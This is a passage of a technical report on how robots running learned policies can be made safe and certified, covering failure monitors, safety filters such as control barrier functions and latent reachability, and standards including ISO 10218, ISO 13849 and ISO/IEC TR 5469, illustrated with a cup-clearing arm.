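The alarm was correct and more than halved the speed, but it didn't prevent the collision. For a speed $v$, response time $t_r$ and braking rate $b$, the warning has to come at least $t_r+v/(2b)$ before contact with a stationary object, which is 0.6 seconds here. At 0.25 metres a second, the minimum is about 0.23 seconds, so the same half-second warning would be enough.

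Long chunks delay the alarm as well. All four monitors calculate a new score only when the policy produces a new chunk, so they are as slow to react to a hand as the policy is.

Published detection times don't show whether an alarm comes early enough. An alarm 30% of the way through a 20-second run comes after six seconds, which is too late if the gripper struck someone after four. *SAFE* is more informative because people marked the moment when each failed run went wrong. In simulation, some alarms may have come before that moment, but in the real-robot examples they came after the policy had frozen or the object had slipped from the gripper. Xu and colleagues show similar examples, with the alarm sounding as a nut slips or a hammer falls. An alarm at that point is early enough to call someone to restart the task, but too late to prevent a spill if the robot is holding a cup of hot tea.

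Stopping can also do harm. Suppose one false alarm in ten comes while the arm is carrying a full, hot cup, and a hard stop then spills it one time in 20. The 100 false alarms in 1,000 runs would cause half a spill on average. If the policy has one hazardous failure in those 1,000 runs, and the monitor has a 90% chance of catching it in time, the monitor prevents 0.9 failures on average and causes 0.5 spills. A gentler stop would spill less but needs an earlier alarm. Halving the braking rate raises the warning time the fast arm needs from 0.6 seconds to 1.1.

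## What can a safety filter guarantee?

A safety filter checks each action the policy proposes, passes those that meet a safety condition, and alters or replaces the others before they reach the motors. A monitor only raises an alarm, so something else has to decide what the arm does next, and a hard stop can spill the tea.

A safety filter appeals to a certifier because its check doesn't depend on the policy. A sound filter would block a dangerous command from any network, so the company could retrain its policy every month and keep the same filter. But a filter has to predict what each command will do, which requires many of the inputs that were missing from the proof.

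### A barrier around a hand

Many filters use a control barrier function $h$, which measures how much safety margin is left. It is positive in safe situations, zero at the limit and negative once the robot has broken the rule. If the gripper must stay at least 5 centimetres from the person's hand, $h$ can be the distance between them minus 5 centimetres.

The filter can't wait until $h$ reaches zero, because a moving gripper needs room to stop. It therefore limits how much of the margin the arm can use up at each decision:

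$$h_{t+1}\ge(1-\alpha)\,h_t$$

The designer chooses $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. If the condition holds at every decision, $h$ may shrink towards zero but never becomes negative. When the policy's action would break the condition, the filter substitutes the closest action that meets it:

$$a_t=\arg\min_a\ \lVert a-a_{\text{policy}}\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad h_{t+1}(a)\ge(1-\alpha)\,h_t$$

Suppose the gripper is 15 centimetres from the hand, so $h$ is 10 centimetres, and $\alpha$ is 0.2. After the next decision, $h$ must be at least 8 centimetres. The policy commands 0.25 metres a second straight towards the hand. At that speed the gripper would move 2.5 centimetres in a tenth of a second, leaving $h$ at 7.5 centimetres. The filter cuts the speed to 0.20 metres a second, which leaves $h$ at exactly 8 centimetres. At the next decision it allows 0.16 metres a second, then about 0.13, so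 the gripper slows smoothly as it gets closer.

If the hand moves towards the gripper at 0.1 metres a second, it uses up one of the two centimetres allowed, and the gripper can approach at only 0.1 metres a second. If the hand moves at 0.4 metres a second, the gripper has to back away at 0.2 metres a second. That works only if the motors can reverse quickly enough and there is no glass behind the gripper.

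The choice of $\alpha$ also depends on how hard the gripper can brake. With $\alpha$ = 0.5, the gripper could continue at full speed until $h$ reached 2.5 centimetres, and would then have to slow from 0.25 to 0.125 metres per second within one decision. That requires braking at 1.25 metres per second squared, but the brakes in the earlier examples can manage only 1.

### What the filter needs to know

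This calculation needs to know how the gripper responds to a command, where the hand is and where it is going, and a formula for $h$ written in advance. The gripper's response is the easiest to supply. The hand's position has to come from a camera, so the filter depends on another vision system, which may miss a hand under a napkin.

Even small errors in these inputs can restrict the gripper considerably. Suppose the predicted positions of the gripper and the hand could each be off by 1 centimetre. In the example above, the filter then has to require a predicted $h$ of 8 + 2 = 10 centimetres, so the gripper can't approach at all. It has to stay 15 centimetres from the hand and can't pick up any cup closer to the hand than that.

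### From known scenes to learned ones

*RAIL* (Jung, Anthony and colleagues, 2024) describes a filter that relies on a full geometric model of the scene. In a test with a robot arm, the policy plans 32 steps and the robot executes the first 8 or 16. Before it does, the filter uses reachability analysis to calculate a volume containing everywhere the arm will pass, including between steps, and checks whether this volume touches an obstacle. It also looks for a stopping manoeuvre that could safely follow those steps. If either check fails, the robot carries out the stopping manoeuvre found at the previous check. As long as the model is right, the robot always has a safe way to stop.

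No collisions occurred with the filter in simulation, while the unfiltered policies collided in 5–35% of their steps. These figures are shares of individual steps, so they don't show how many runs included a collision. In a maze, a diffusion policy reached the goal every time but did so without breaking a safety rule in only 15% of runs. The filter raised that to 97%. (The training data for this test deliberately included collisions.)

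The filter helped less when an arm had to move a can through clutter. The share of runs that were both safe and successful rose from 58% to 68% for a diffusion policy but fell from 62% to 58% for ACT. Without the filter, the policies had succeeded partly by pushing the clutter aside. The filter also made the diffusion policy take nearly twice as long, because it kept rejecting the policy's plans.

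Jung and colleagues assume that the filter has the robot's true state and the objects' positions and physics. In tests on a real arm, they modelled wine glasses and stacked blocks as boxes, located them with printed markers, and assumed they stayed still. Checking each plan took about 0.42 seconds, during which a hand moving at 1 metre a second travels about 42 centimetres.

A latent safety filter replaces the hand-built model with one learned from images. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, first train a world model, which compresses each observation into a list of numbers $z$, the latent state, and predicts how $z$ changes after an action. People label images as safe or failed, and a classifier $\ell(z)$ learns to give safe ones a positive score and failed ones a negative score. Reinforcement learning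 inside the world model then approximates

$$V(z)=\min\Bigl\{\ell(z),\ \max_a\ \mathbb{E}\bigl[V(z')\bigr]\Bigr\}$$

where $z'$ is the next latent state. $V$ is the worst score the robot should expect from now on if it does its best to avoid failure. Suppose a cup is tipping but no tea has left it, so $\ell$ is still +0.5, and even the best action leads to a state with $V$ = −0.3. Then $V$ is already −0.3, and it is too late to prevent the spill. The filter therefore takes over while $V$ is still positive and executes the action that keeps $V$ highest.

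The filter cut safety violations by 63.6% compared with an imitation-learned policy, so over a third remained. Nakamura and colleagues say that even a perfect solution would offer assurance only with respect to the data used to train the world model and the classifier. The formula also averages over imagined futures, so an action can pass despite a rare bad outcome. For example, if an action keeps the cup upright in nine out of ten imagined futures, each valued at 0.5, and tips it in the tenth, valued at −1, the average is +0.35 and the action passes.

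### When the learned model is wrong

*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) warns that a world model can hallucinate where it lacks data. One remedy is to train several predictors and treat a state as unsafe if their predictions disagree.

But the predictors can agree and all be wrong. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) trained a world model on 1,500 simulated drives, then added a slippery area where the car went 1.5 times as fast. Disagreement among the predictors stayed low there, and the existing filters they tried let the car hit an obstacle. Their own filter compares each predicted latent state with the one inferred from the next image. When recent errors are large, it considers a wider range of states around its prediction and uses the worst value of $V$ among them. In the slippery area, it intervened early enough to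 avoid the obstacle.

Their theorem limits how often the prediction error exceeds this range, with high probability and for runs that resemble the calibration runs. For a run of 200 decisions, with error targets of 5% for both the online adjustment and the calibration and an adjustment step of 0.05, the limit is 20% of decisions, or 40. One such error may be enough to cause a spill, so the theorem does not directly limit how often the robot will fail.

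### Filters that do not model the motion

TAIL-Safe learns from the outcomes of whole runs instead of learning a dynamics model. Ahmed and Begum build a digital twin, a virtual copy of the scene, from 100 photographs of the table. They use Gaussian splatting, which represents objects as many small coloured blobs, and the process takes about 20 minutes. They then run the policy about 500 times per task in the twin, moving objects by up to 5 centimetres, turning them by up to 30 degrees and adding noise. About 40% of these runs fail, which provides failure data without breaking anything.

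At each moment, three scores measure whether the target object is in view, whether it looks familiar to the policy, and whether the gripper is well placed to grasp it. One network combines them into a single score. A second network, the Q-function, estimates the lowest value this score will reach during the rest of the run. If the estimate for a proposed action is negative, the filter adjusts the action in small steps that raise the estimate, and halts if ten steps aren't enough.

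On a real arm, the policy alone succeeded in 20% of runs on one task and 25% on the other. With the filter, it succeeded in all 50 runs on each. The 25% can't be exact, because 25% of 50 runs is 12.5. By the bound given earlier, 50 successes in 50 runs are compatible with a failure rate of up to 5.8%. Ahmed and Begum call their assurance empirical and say it covers only changes like those in the twin. The twin reproduces the look of the scene and the arm's geometry, but not contact forces, and it had predicted success for 8% of the grasps that failed in reality. Like the monitors described earlier, the filter checks for task success, not harm.

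Their comparisons show that a filter can detect danger well and still be poor at correcting the robot's actions. A barrier function learned from the same data separated safe from unsafe moments almost perfectly, but it was nearly flat in unsafe regions and so gave little indication of which way to move. Corrections based on it reached a safe action only 6.9% of the time, as judged by a reference Q-function. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (Nakamura, Bishop and Man, 2025) reports a related fault in latent filters. These filters learn their values only from practice with the safety policy, so the values are inaccurate for the task policy's actions, which the barrier has to assess.

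The execution guarantee from Ahmed and colleagues requires even less. It uses the demonstrations, the policy's own vision network and the camera's geometry, but no failed runs. The safe region is the set of arm positions from which the goal is visible and looks familiar to that network. Ahmed and colleagues test many positions near the demonstrated paths by rendering the view from each. The recovery controller then changes the policy's action as little as possible.

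The guarantee depends on the assumption that a policy will reach any goal it can see and recognise. The paper gives continuity of natural scenes as a reason to expect this but doesn't prove it, and its method doesn't model grasping. A policy could therefore see a cup perfectly and still knock it over. The paper also assumes that the robot can move freely in any direction. Under its stated condition, a robot that stays in the region always reaches the goal, but the real robot succeeded in only 79–87% of runs with the recovery controller.

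The formulas in the paper have errors too. They define $h$ as the product of two scores between 0 and 1, so the region where $h\ge0$ includes every position. The recovery condition limits how fast $h$ can rise instead of how fast it can fall. The software may well be correct, but a certifier would have to inspect it instead of relying on the published proof.

### Choosing among the policy's own actions

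A diffusion policy can propose many different actions for the same observation. Moroncelli and Roveda (2026), in *Certify, Then Select*, use this to avoid editing actions where possible. Their method, CAST, applies a constraint that may arrive after training. At each decision it does the following:

1. It draws several action chunks, usually eight, from the frozen policy.
2. It certifies each chunk by checking that it meets the constraint with room for error.
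3. It executes the certified chunk that a critic, made up of five small networks, ranks highest. The critic learned to predict task success from the policy's earlier runs.
4. If no chunk passes, it uses an ordinary filter's correction or a backup such as braking.

For a constraint on distance, a chunk passes if, at every step $j$,

$$h(\hat p_j,\hat\xi_j)-\delta-q_j\ \ge\ (1-\alpha)^j\,h_0$$

where $\hat p_j$ and $\hat\xi_j$ are the predicted positions of the robot and the hazard, $\delta$ and $q_j$ are allowances for errors in those predictions, and $h_0$ is the margin at the start. This is the barrier condition from the hand example, applied to a whole chunk. The check can also include a braking manoeuvre after the chunk.

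If the starting state is safe and the predictions stay within their allowances, no step of a certified chunk breaks the constraint, however bad the critic is. To find out how often the hazard forecast stays within its allowance, Moroncelli and Roveda calibrate $q_j$ by conformal prediction on recordings of the hazard. Their theorem then says

$$P(\text{constraint broken during a run})\ \le\ \varepsilon+P(\mathcal{B})$$

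Here $\varepsilon$ is the chosen error rate for the forecast, and $\mathcal{B}$ is the event that the robot's own position differs from its predicted position by more than the remaining margin. The calibration doesn't cover $P(\mathcal{B})$, so the theorem doesn't quantify it.

In simulated tests of moving a can, $\mathcal{B}$ happened in 3–12% of runs. For CAST it happened in 12%, which with $\varepsilon$ = 5% makes the total 17%. The robot had no collisions in those 200 runs, and the simple count gives a bound of 1.5% from that fact alone, under the same conditions. The theorem is more useful for identifying what to measure than for the total it gives.

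The calibration also assumes that the robot doesn't affect how the hazard moves. That may be reasonable for a conveyor belt, but a person may pull her hand back when the gripper approaches, or reach out to save her cup. Recordings made without the robot wouldn't include either reaction. Reducing $\varepsilon$ to one in 1,000 would take about 1,000 recordings, and they would still lack these reactions.

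### What CAST adds to an ordinary filter

The table shows the share of 200 simulated runs in which the robot moved the can and satisfied the constraint throughout. One set of runs had an obstacle sweeping across the workspace, and the other limited the average effort of the robot's commands.

| Method | Moving obstacle | Effort limit |
|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 34% | 0% |
| Standard filter | 61% | 37% |
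| Certify chunks, no critic | 60% | 39% |
| Critic chooses, then filter edits | 89% | 46% |
| CAST | 89% | 70% |

With the moving obstacle, the gain from 61% to 89% comes from the critic, since using it to choose a chunk first and filtering afterwards does just as well. Even with no constraint, the policy completes only 56% of its runs, and using the critic to pick the best of eight chunks raises this to 91%. The standard filter already prevented most violations. Across five constraints, at most 2.5% of runs with the filter broke the constraint, compared with 0.5% for CAST and up to 73.5% for the policy alone.

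Certifying first matters under the effort limit, where the filter makes large changes. It scales down the critic's favourite chunk, and the resulting weak motion may not do what the critic expected. CAST looks for a chunk that already fits the limit. (The standard filter in this test was stricter than the limit required. With a comparable rule it reached 46% in another test, against 71% for CAST.)

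CAST's guarantee covers only certified chunks, and sometimes none are available. With an obstacle 12 centimetres in radius, every filtered method broke the constraint in about 30% of runs, because often no sampled chunk passed and the correction used instead could fail too. In a task of fitting a nut onto a peg, violations occurred only in runs that included an uncertified fallback, not in any of the 554 runs that used only certified chunks. A certifier should therefore examine what the robot does when it has no certified action.

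In a separate comparison, drawing 32 chunks instead of 8 lowered success with the moving obstacle from 87% to 77%, because a larger batch is more likely to include a bad chunk that the critic overrates and selects. All these tests were in simulation.

### Safe actions that lead to dead ends

An ordinary filter checks whether an action is safe, but not whether the policy can continue the task afterwards. Suppose the person's forearm lies between the gripper and a cup. The filter diverts the gripper along the edge of the allowed region, to a place where no demonstrator put it. The camera image is now unlike those in the demonstrations, the policy keeps commanding the blocked motion, and the arm hovers beside the person without clearing the cup.

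CAST's certified chunks are at least motions that the policy could have produced itself. Moroncelli and Roveda prove that choosing among $N$ samples makes any certified chunk at most $N$ times as likely as it would be if the policy kept sampling until a chunk passed. A filter's edits have no such limit, because they typically land exactly on the boundary of the allowed region, where the policy's own samples land with probability zero.

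But a certified chunk can lead somewhere with few safe options. The arm might safely enter the gap between a wine glass and the person's elbow and then have no certified way out. If each sample has a 20% chance of passing, at least one of eight passes 83% of the time, but if that chance drops to 1%, at least one passes only 8% of the time.

In simulation, a wheeled robot sometimes got stuck like this when a new keep-out zone blocked one of the two routes it had learned past an obstacle. It stopped short of its goal in 20% of runs with a standard filter and 15% with CAST. A simulated quadrotor with a standard filter never entered its no-fly zone, so every run counted as safe under the filter's constraint, but it crashed in 56% of runs because the filter's edits to its thrust disturbed the rest of the flight.

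An extended version, CAST-V, simulates what the policy might do after each certified chunk and counts how often certified chunks remain available. Looking eight decisions ahead raised the wheeled robot's success from 81% to 99%, while looking four or fewer ahead gave only 80–83%. For the quadrotor, success rose from 68% to 93%. This takes 10 to 50 times as long per decision and requires a good simulator. In the can task, CAST-V used an exact copy of the simulated world, which no real robot has. CAST-V also made the robot too cautious around a fixed pillar, where success fell from 88% to 77%.

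Another version needs no simulated continuations because it learns from logs of earlier runs which chunks tend to leave safe options. It reached 95% on the wheeled robot and 98% on the quadrotor. For the cup-clearing arm, someone would have to collect those logs near people, or with a dummy that moves like a person.

Stopping isn't always safe either, because a person who leans into a stationary gripper holding hot tea can still get burned. Moroncelli and Roveda ran a test with a pedestrian crossing the robot's path, using certified braking as the fallback and calibrating the forecast over whole runs. All 50 contacts in that setup happened after the robot had stopped.

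### Hazards without a formula

A limit on distance to a hand is easy to write as a formula once the hand's position is known, but a rule against spilling or knocking something over is much harder. In one simulated task, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy let the robot touch, push and tilt objects as long as none fell over. The task requires contact, so no keep-out distance can express that rule. Their filter learns it from labelled images.

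In another test, on a real arm lifting an open bag of sweets, the filter corrected a human operator's motions when they would have caused a spill. It still worked with bags of other colours and against new backgrounds. The world model needs varied data for this, including examples of failures, and spills are much easier to record with sweets than with hot tea.

The labels also define the hazard before the robot goes into use. *AnySafe* (2025) lets a user specify a new hazard with an image, without retraining the filter, because the filter is trained with images from the world model's data as possible constraints. If an owner shows it a picture of tea on the tablecloth, the filter must still determine which other scenes count as the same hazard. A single picture doesn't specify, for example, whether tea on the floor or wine on the cloth should count.

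A learned filter also can't distinguish situations that differ only in details discarded by its encoder, the network that compresses the images. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) studies how cautious the filter must be as a result. If the encoder discards the level of tea in a cup, the filter can't tell a full cup from a nearly empty one, just as it can't tell a hot cup from a cold one that looks the same to the camera. Some designs add the safety labels to the world model's training, and others train a separate encoder on the labels alone. Both approaches can preserve details that matter for labelled hazards, but they don't help with hazards that nobody thought to label.

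For some hazards, engineers can substitute a rule that is easier to enforce. They can keep every cup upright and limit the arm's acceleration, which makes spills less likely even if the filter can't recognise a spill. The limit has to be low enough for the fullest cup, so the arm also moves slowly with cups that are almost empty.

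## How are robots that run learned policies certified today?

When a robot runs a learned policy, its certificate today typically covers the arm and the parts that stop it, slow it or limit its force. An assessor may also examine the finished installation, but seldom judges the policy itself. Certifiers rely instead on limits they know how to assess, such as a limit on acceleration. Such a limit works the same way whichever policy commands the arm, as long as something other than the policy enforces it.

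### Stopping, slowing and limiting force

These parts perform safety functions. In the definition used by ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2023), the final draft of a technical report called TR 5469, a safety function brings a machine to a safe state, or keeps it there, in the face of a specific hazardous event. (IEC is the International Electrotechnical Commission, which sets electrical standards.)

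Industrial robots share a common set of these safety functions. The set in ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), whose Part 1 (ISO 10218-1) covers the robot itself, includes an emergency stop, which a person triggers; a protective stop, which a sensor or guard can trigger; and limits on speed, stopping time and stopping distance. Two other functions let people work close to a moving robot.

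The first is speed and separation monitoring. A sensor measures the distance to the nearest person, and the robot slows or stops before that distance gets too small. The minimum distance is roughly

$$S=v_h(t_r+t_s)+v_r t_r+d_s+C$$

where $v_h$ and $v_r$ are the speeds of the person and the robot, $t_r$ is the response time, $t_s$ and $d_s$ are the braking time and distance, and $C$ allows for sensor error and for a hand reaching past the sensor. Engineers often assume that a person approaches at 1.6 metres a second. With the cup-clearing arm's usual figures, the distance is 1.6 × 0.35 + 0.025 + 0.031 ≈ 0.62 metres before adding $C$. Someone seated at the table is closer than that to most of the cups, so the arm would spend much of its time waiting.

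Power and force limiting allows contact but keeps it gentle. A simple model treats the body part as a spring of stiffness $k$, which gives a peak force of

$$F=v\sqrt{k\,m},\qquad \frac{1}{m}=\frac{1}{m_{\text{robot}}}+\frac{1}{m_{\text{body part}}}$$

Suppose the moving part of the arm acts like a 5-kilogram mass, a person's hand weighs 0.6 kilograms, and it takes 75 newtons to compress the hand by a millimetre. If the arm hits the hand at 0.25 metres a second, the peak force is about 50 newtons, and at 1 metre a second it is about 200. An assessor can measure the force on the real machine and compare it with a limit for that part of the body. The result holds for any policy that can't exceed the speed limit, but a fork in the gripper would concentrate the same force on a much smaller area.

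### What performance level d means

A protective stop is useful only if it works when someone needs it. Two standards rate how reliably a safety function does its job. ISO 13849 gives it a performance level from a to e, and IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, gives it a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4. For functions in frequent or continuous use, the levels correspond to these ranges:

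| Dangerous failures per hour | ISO 13849 | IEC 61508 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | a | no level |
| 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 | b and c | SIL 1 |
| 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million | d | SIL 2 |
| 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | e | SIL 3 |

UL Solutions, which sells certification, says in its article *Applying Automotive AI Safety Lessons to Robotics and Automation* that collaborative robots and industrial automation are expected to meet SIL 2 and performance level d.

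A dangerous failure here is one that leaves the function unable to protect anyone, for instance because a stuck relay keeps the motors powered. At the highest failure rate level d allows, a fleet of 1,000 arms running day and night would have about nine such failures a year. Each would injure someone only if the arm needed to stop before anyone noticed the fault.

Engineers calculate the rate from data on components. Suppose a relay fails dangerously once in 50 years of continuous operation on average, or about 2.3 times per million hours. That is too often for level d. If self-tests catch 90% of these failures in time, the rate falls to about 0.23 per million hours, which is within the range. In practice, engineers also assign a lower rate to designs with two channels, where one can stop the arm if the other fails, and check for faults that could disable both. Designers must also follow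 a controlled process for specifying, writing and checking the software, because data on component wear can't predict programming mistakes.

The policy has no equivalent of the relay's data. Its weights don't wear out, and its errors are what ISO/IEC calls systematic failures, which have a definite cause and can be removed only by changing the design or a similar factor. The ice-pouring policy, for example, usually failed when another red object was in view, so its failure rate per hour depends both on the network and on how often red objects turn up in the user's kitchen.

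A policy also lacks the precise definition of failure that a protective stop has. Moving at full speed is correct when the robot carries a cold cup past an empty chair, but dangerous if the cup is hot and a toddler is sitting there. Even if failure were defined for each situation, showing a rate below one failure per million hours would take about 3 million hours without a failure, by the bound given earlier. The controlled development process can't make up for the missing hours, because it starts from a written specification, which a policy learned from demonstrations doesn't have.

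### What ISO 10218 requires of the application

A certified robot arm can still be part of a dangerous installation, for instance if someone fits it with a knife, so ISO treats the robot alone as partly completed machinery. Part 2 of ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (ISO 10218-2, 2025) covers the robot application, which consists of the robot, its gripper, the objects it handles, its task program and the supporting equipment. The company that assembles these must assess the risks, choose safety functions that perform well enough, and verify and validate the result.

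ISO avoids the term "collaborative robot" in Part 2 because only an application can be verified and validated as collaborative. In a robot with a cloned policy, the weights take the place of a task program. On a natural reading, retraining them changes the application, so the company has to consider whether its risk assessment still holds. This can take fairly little work if the safety functions would keep the arm within limits under the worst possible commands.

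The United States has adopted both parts as a national standard, ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025. According to A3 (2025), the trade association that publishes it, the revision clarifies the functional safety requirements, sorts robots into classes with matching safety functions and test methods, and adds guidance on cybersecurity. A third part, for companies that use robots, completed the standard in October 2025 (The Robot Report, 2025). CEN has adopted Part 1 as a European standard (*Robotics*, 2025).

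The cup-clearing arm falls outside these standards once it enters a home. ISO's scope excludes consumer products, service robots that the public can reach, and any place open to the public or to adults who don't work there. A factory canteen closed to visitors might qualify. ANSI similarly describes the American standard for mobile industrial robots as guidance mainly for structured and semi-structured sites where people have been trained to work with the robots, training that dinner guests in a home would lack.

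### Machine learning inside a safety function

A camera that recognises people could make separation monitoring much less restrictive than a sensor that reacts to anything nearby. It would probably use a neural network, though, and established standards offer little guidance on certifying one. The draft of ISO/IEC TR 5469 says that mature functional safety standards do not cover AI, and that some explicitly forbid it. The final report, published in January 2024, provides guidance rather than requirements that a product could be certified against.

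The draft sorts uses of AI by their effect on safety. The examples in the right-hand column apply its levels to the cup-clearing arm.

| Level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, and can make its decisions automatically | A network triggers the protective stop when it detects a hand |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, but makes no automatic decisions | A network reports that the safety camera's lens is dirty |
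| B1, B2 | Used only while developing the safety system | A network helps engineers choose the stop's settings |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | A policy that often moves towards people |
| D | Outside the safety function, and isolated from it | A network that counts cups for the owner's phone |

A policy belongs at level C rather than level D, even if the stop runs on separate hardware, because ISO/IEC's examples of level C include AI that changes how often the safety system has to act. Suppose a camera-based stop misses one approach in 100,000. If the policy moves towards somebody once a day, the stop misses an approach about once every 270 years. If a retrained policy does so 100 times a day, the stop misses one every 2.7 years, although nobody has changed the stop. A company therefore has to track its policy's behaviour even when the certificate doesn't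 cover the policy.

The ISO/IEC draft also puts an AI component in Class I if developers can build and review it with existing safety standards. A small model of a well-understood physical relationship could plausibly meet this test. But the draft's warnings about training data apply to a large network that recognises people in any clothing and light. According to the draft, a model is incorrect where its training data leave out important cases, and further training on common cases can make it fit rare but real ones less well.

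A series still being written, TS 22440, will contain actual requirements. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the German standards body's page for Part 1, lists the same three subjects as TR 5469: AI within a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard a system using AI, and AI as a tool for developing safety functions. Engineers would use Part 1 alongside the existing standards. BSI, the British standards body, says a joint group of AI and functional safety experts is writing the series. Part 3, which contains examples, was still a committee draft when ISO/IEC closed comments on it in April 2026.

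Michael Kindermann, head of functional safety at the sensor maker Pepperl+Fuchs, says in *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI* (2025) that an engineer who used AI in a safety function today would have to explain why he took the risk. Kindermann adds that engineers may one day have to explain why they didn't use AI, if it would have prevented an accident.

### Robots that fall when they stop

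A protective stop that cuts the power is usually safe for an arm bolted to a table, apart from the risk from what it is holding, but it makes a two-legged robot fall over. That fall can be a greater hazard than the one the stop was meant to prevent. If the robot weighs 60 kilograms and its centre of mass is 0.9 metres above the floor, the fall releases up to about 530 joules. The cup-clearing arm, with its 5 kilograms moving at 0.25 metres a second, carries about 0.16 joules.

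ISO is writing a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that must balance, including four-legged and wheeled ones. Carole Franklin, who directs A3's robot standards work, told ZDNet Korea in February 2026 that the project was approved in May 2025 and that the standard should be published around May 2028. Until then, makers of these robots have no dedicated international safety standard to certify them against. The new standard mainly concerns balance, so it won't necessarily settle how to assess a learned policy. Franklin also mentioned a new ISO working group on humanoid robot data sets, which she expects to discuss what data AI-based humanoids need to be safe and reliable.

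### What the law requires

Standards aren't laws, as Franklin points out, but customers and regulators can make compliance a practical necessity. In the European Union, the Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) applies from 20 January 2027. Makers of most machinery can assess their own products before adding the CE mark. However, an independent body must assess safety components with fully or partially "self-evolving" behaviour that use machine learning to perform a safety function. If a maker builds such a system into a machine, the independent body has to assess only that system, not the whole machine.

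Whether the cup-clearing arm would need independent assessment depends on what its network does. A policy that moves cups while a conventional stop protects the person isn't performing a safety function, so this rule wouldn't require an independent body to assess it. A learned monitor might need that assessment if the maker relies on it to prevent injuries. Even then, the maker could argue that a network whose weights were frozen before sale doesn't evolve. An opponent could reply that the network still needs an outside check because its behaviour came from data rather than a specification. The regulation also prohibits a self-evolving control system from making a machine act beyond its defined task and movement space. A conventional limiter can keep the arm within its movement space, but it is much harder to keep the arm within its defined task.

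The EU's AI Act, as passed in 2024, classed AI as high-risk if it was a safety component of machinery that needed an independent assessment. An amendment of July 2026 postponed the Act's duties for high-risk AI. The first of these now start in December 2027, after the Machinery Regulation takes effect.

China is planning mandatory standards for humanoid robots. In August 2026 its industry ministry proposed at least 100 key standards by 2028, on subjects including capability testing and safety governance, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026). In December the ministry announced plans for nine compulsory standards, including ones on electrical safety, mechanical safety and ethical design, according to 周 and 张's Xinhua report *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (2026). The ethics standard would require a robot to identify itself as a robot,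 ask for confirmation before intimate physical contact and carry a unique code that nobody can alter. The ministry asked for comments by 9 December on whether to start work on the standards, so makers can't yet certify anything against them.

### What two certified products cover

In February 2026, the Californian company Mantis Robotics announced that SGS Fimko, a Finnish testing company, had certified its MR-1 arm, which works without a fence, to ISO 10218-1 and ISO 13849-1 (*MR-1 Robot Arm Now Certified to ISO 10218 and ISO 13849*, 2026). The arm has 47 safety functions, all at performance level d, and slows down when its sensors detect something moving nearby. It can lift 5 kilograms, reach 0.9 metres and move at up to 10 metres a second. At that speed it would cover its full reach in 0.09 seconds, so its safety depends heavily on those sensors.

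Suppose the cup-clearing company buys this arm and installs its own policy.

| Part of the finished robot | Do the MR-1's certificates cover it? |
|---|---|
| Design of the arm | Yes, under ISO 10218-1 |
| Safety functions built into the arm | Yes, at performance level d |
| Gripper, cups, tray and table | No, they belong to the application in ISO 10218-2 |
| The cloned policy | No |
| Use in a home | No, ISO 10218 covers industrial settings |

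The announcement's title mentions "ISO 10218" without the part number, so a hurried buyer could think the certificate covers the application too. Mantis Robotics calls the arm safe out of the box and credits "Physical AI" with removing the trade-off between speed and safety, but doesn't say whether any learned component takes part in the certified functions. If one does, the certificate would be an important precedent. Level d alone doesn't show that one does, because a conventional distance sensor with conventional logic could earn the same rating.

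Other certificates cover parts that robot makers build into their robots. NVIDIA sells a platform called Halos for Robotics, which combines a computer, an operating system and designs for safety applications. The company says the operating system, Halos Core, is certified to automotive safety standards. The computer has a physically separate section, with its own power and clock, that NVIDIA describes as capable of SIL 3. This means a robot maker could use that section in a function rated at SIL 3, after doing the rest of the work. The rating doesn't extend to a policy running on the main processor. NVIDIA also says its robotics middleware, the software that connects a robot's programs, isn't yet for safety applications.

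### Is this enough outside the fence?

NVIDIA argues that traditional safety, built for structured environments, stops working when robots leave their cages, and that AI-driven safety has to take over. In one of its designs, cameras around a worksite spot people that the robot's own sensors can't detect, and AI agents then adjust what the robot does. UL Solutions argues more mildly that older automation assumed predictable motion in controlled zones, and that robots among people bring new risks such as sensor limitations and unpredictable movement. It recommends borrowing methods from self-driving cars, including structured safety cases. Both companies sell what they recommend, and NVIDIA also says it leads the work on TS 22440.

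The existing approach can be defended on the grounds that it has never depended on understanding the software that chooses the robot's motion. Mantis Robotics presents its arm as proof that certified safety functions can replace the fence without making the robot slow. ISO also requires a separate assessment of every application, which can cover new hazards because the assessor has to consider the actual objects and people involved.

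NVIDIA's own platform seems closer to conventional safety design than its slogan implies. It keeps a separate safety processor, and one version runs the safety-critical software apart from the AI on an established real-time operating system. The AI mostly adds better perception. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most dealt with physical safety, while research was slow to take up the key safety standards. Few researchers have tried to apply the existing methods in homes, so it is harder to say how well they would work there.

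The defenders have the better argument about collisions with the arm itself. Speed, force and stopping distance can be measured, and a certified limit on them is stronger evidence than anything available for the policy. But the critics are right about hazards that depend on what an object is, because a force sensor cannot detect that a cup contains scalding tea, or that the thing beside it is a baby's hand rather than a napkin. A learned safety function might recognise both, but a certifier would have to assess that network's training data, blind spots and rare failures, and would face the same difficulties as with the policy. The network would at least have a narrower task, and engineers can label and test "hand within 20 centimetres" far more easily than "clears the table safely".

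## Which safety methods fit the evidence that is missing?

A maker who can't get one kind of evidence can often choose a safety measure that doesn't need it. For each of the six gaps in the evidence for the cup-clearing arm, the table lists such a measure, the assumption it relies on and the risk that remains.

| Gap | What can stand in | What it assumes | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
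| No specification | A written list of hazards, with a limit for each | The list includes the hazards that matter | Nobody listed the cat |
| No environment model | Limits on speed, mass and force | The drive electronics enforce the limits, and the limits are low enough | Harm that takes almost no force, such as tipping a hot drink |
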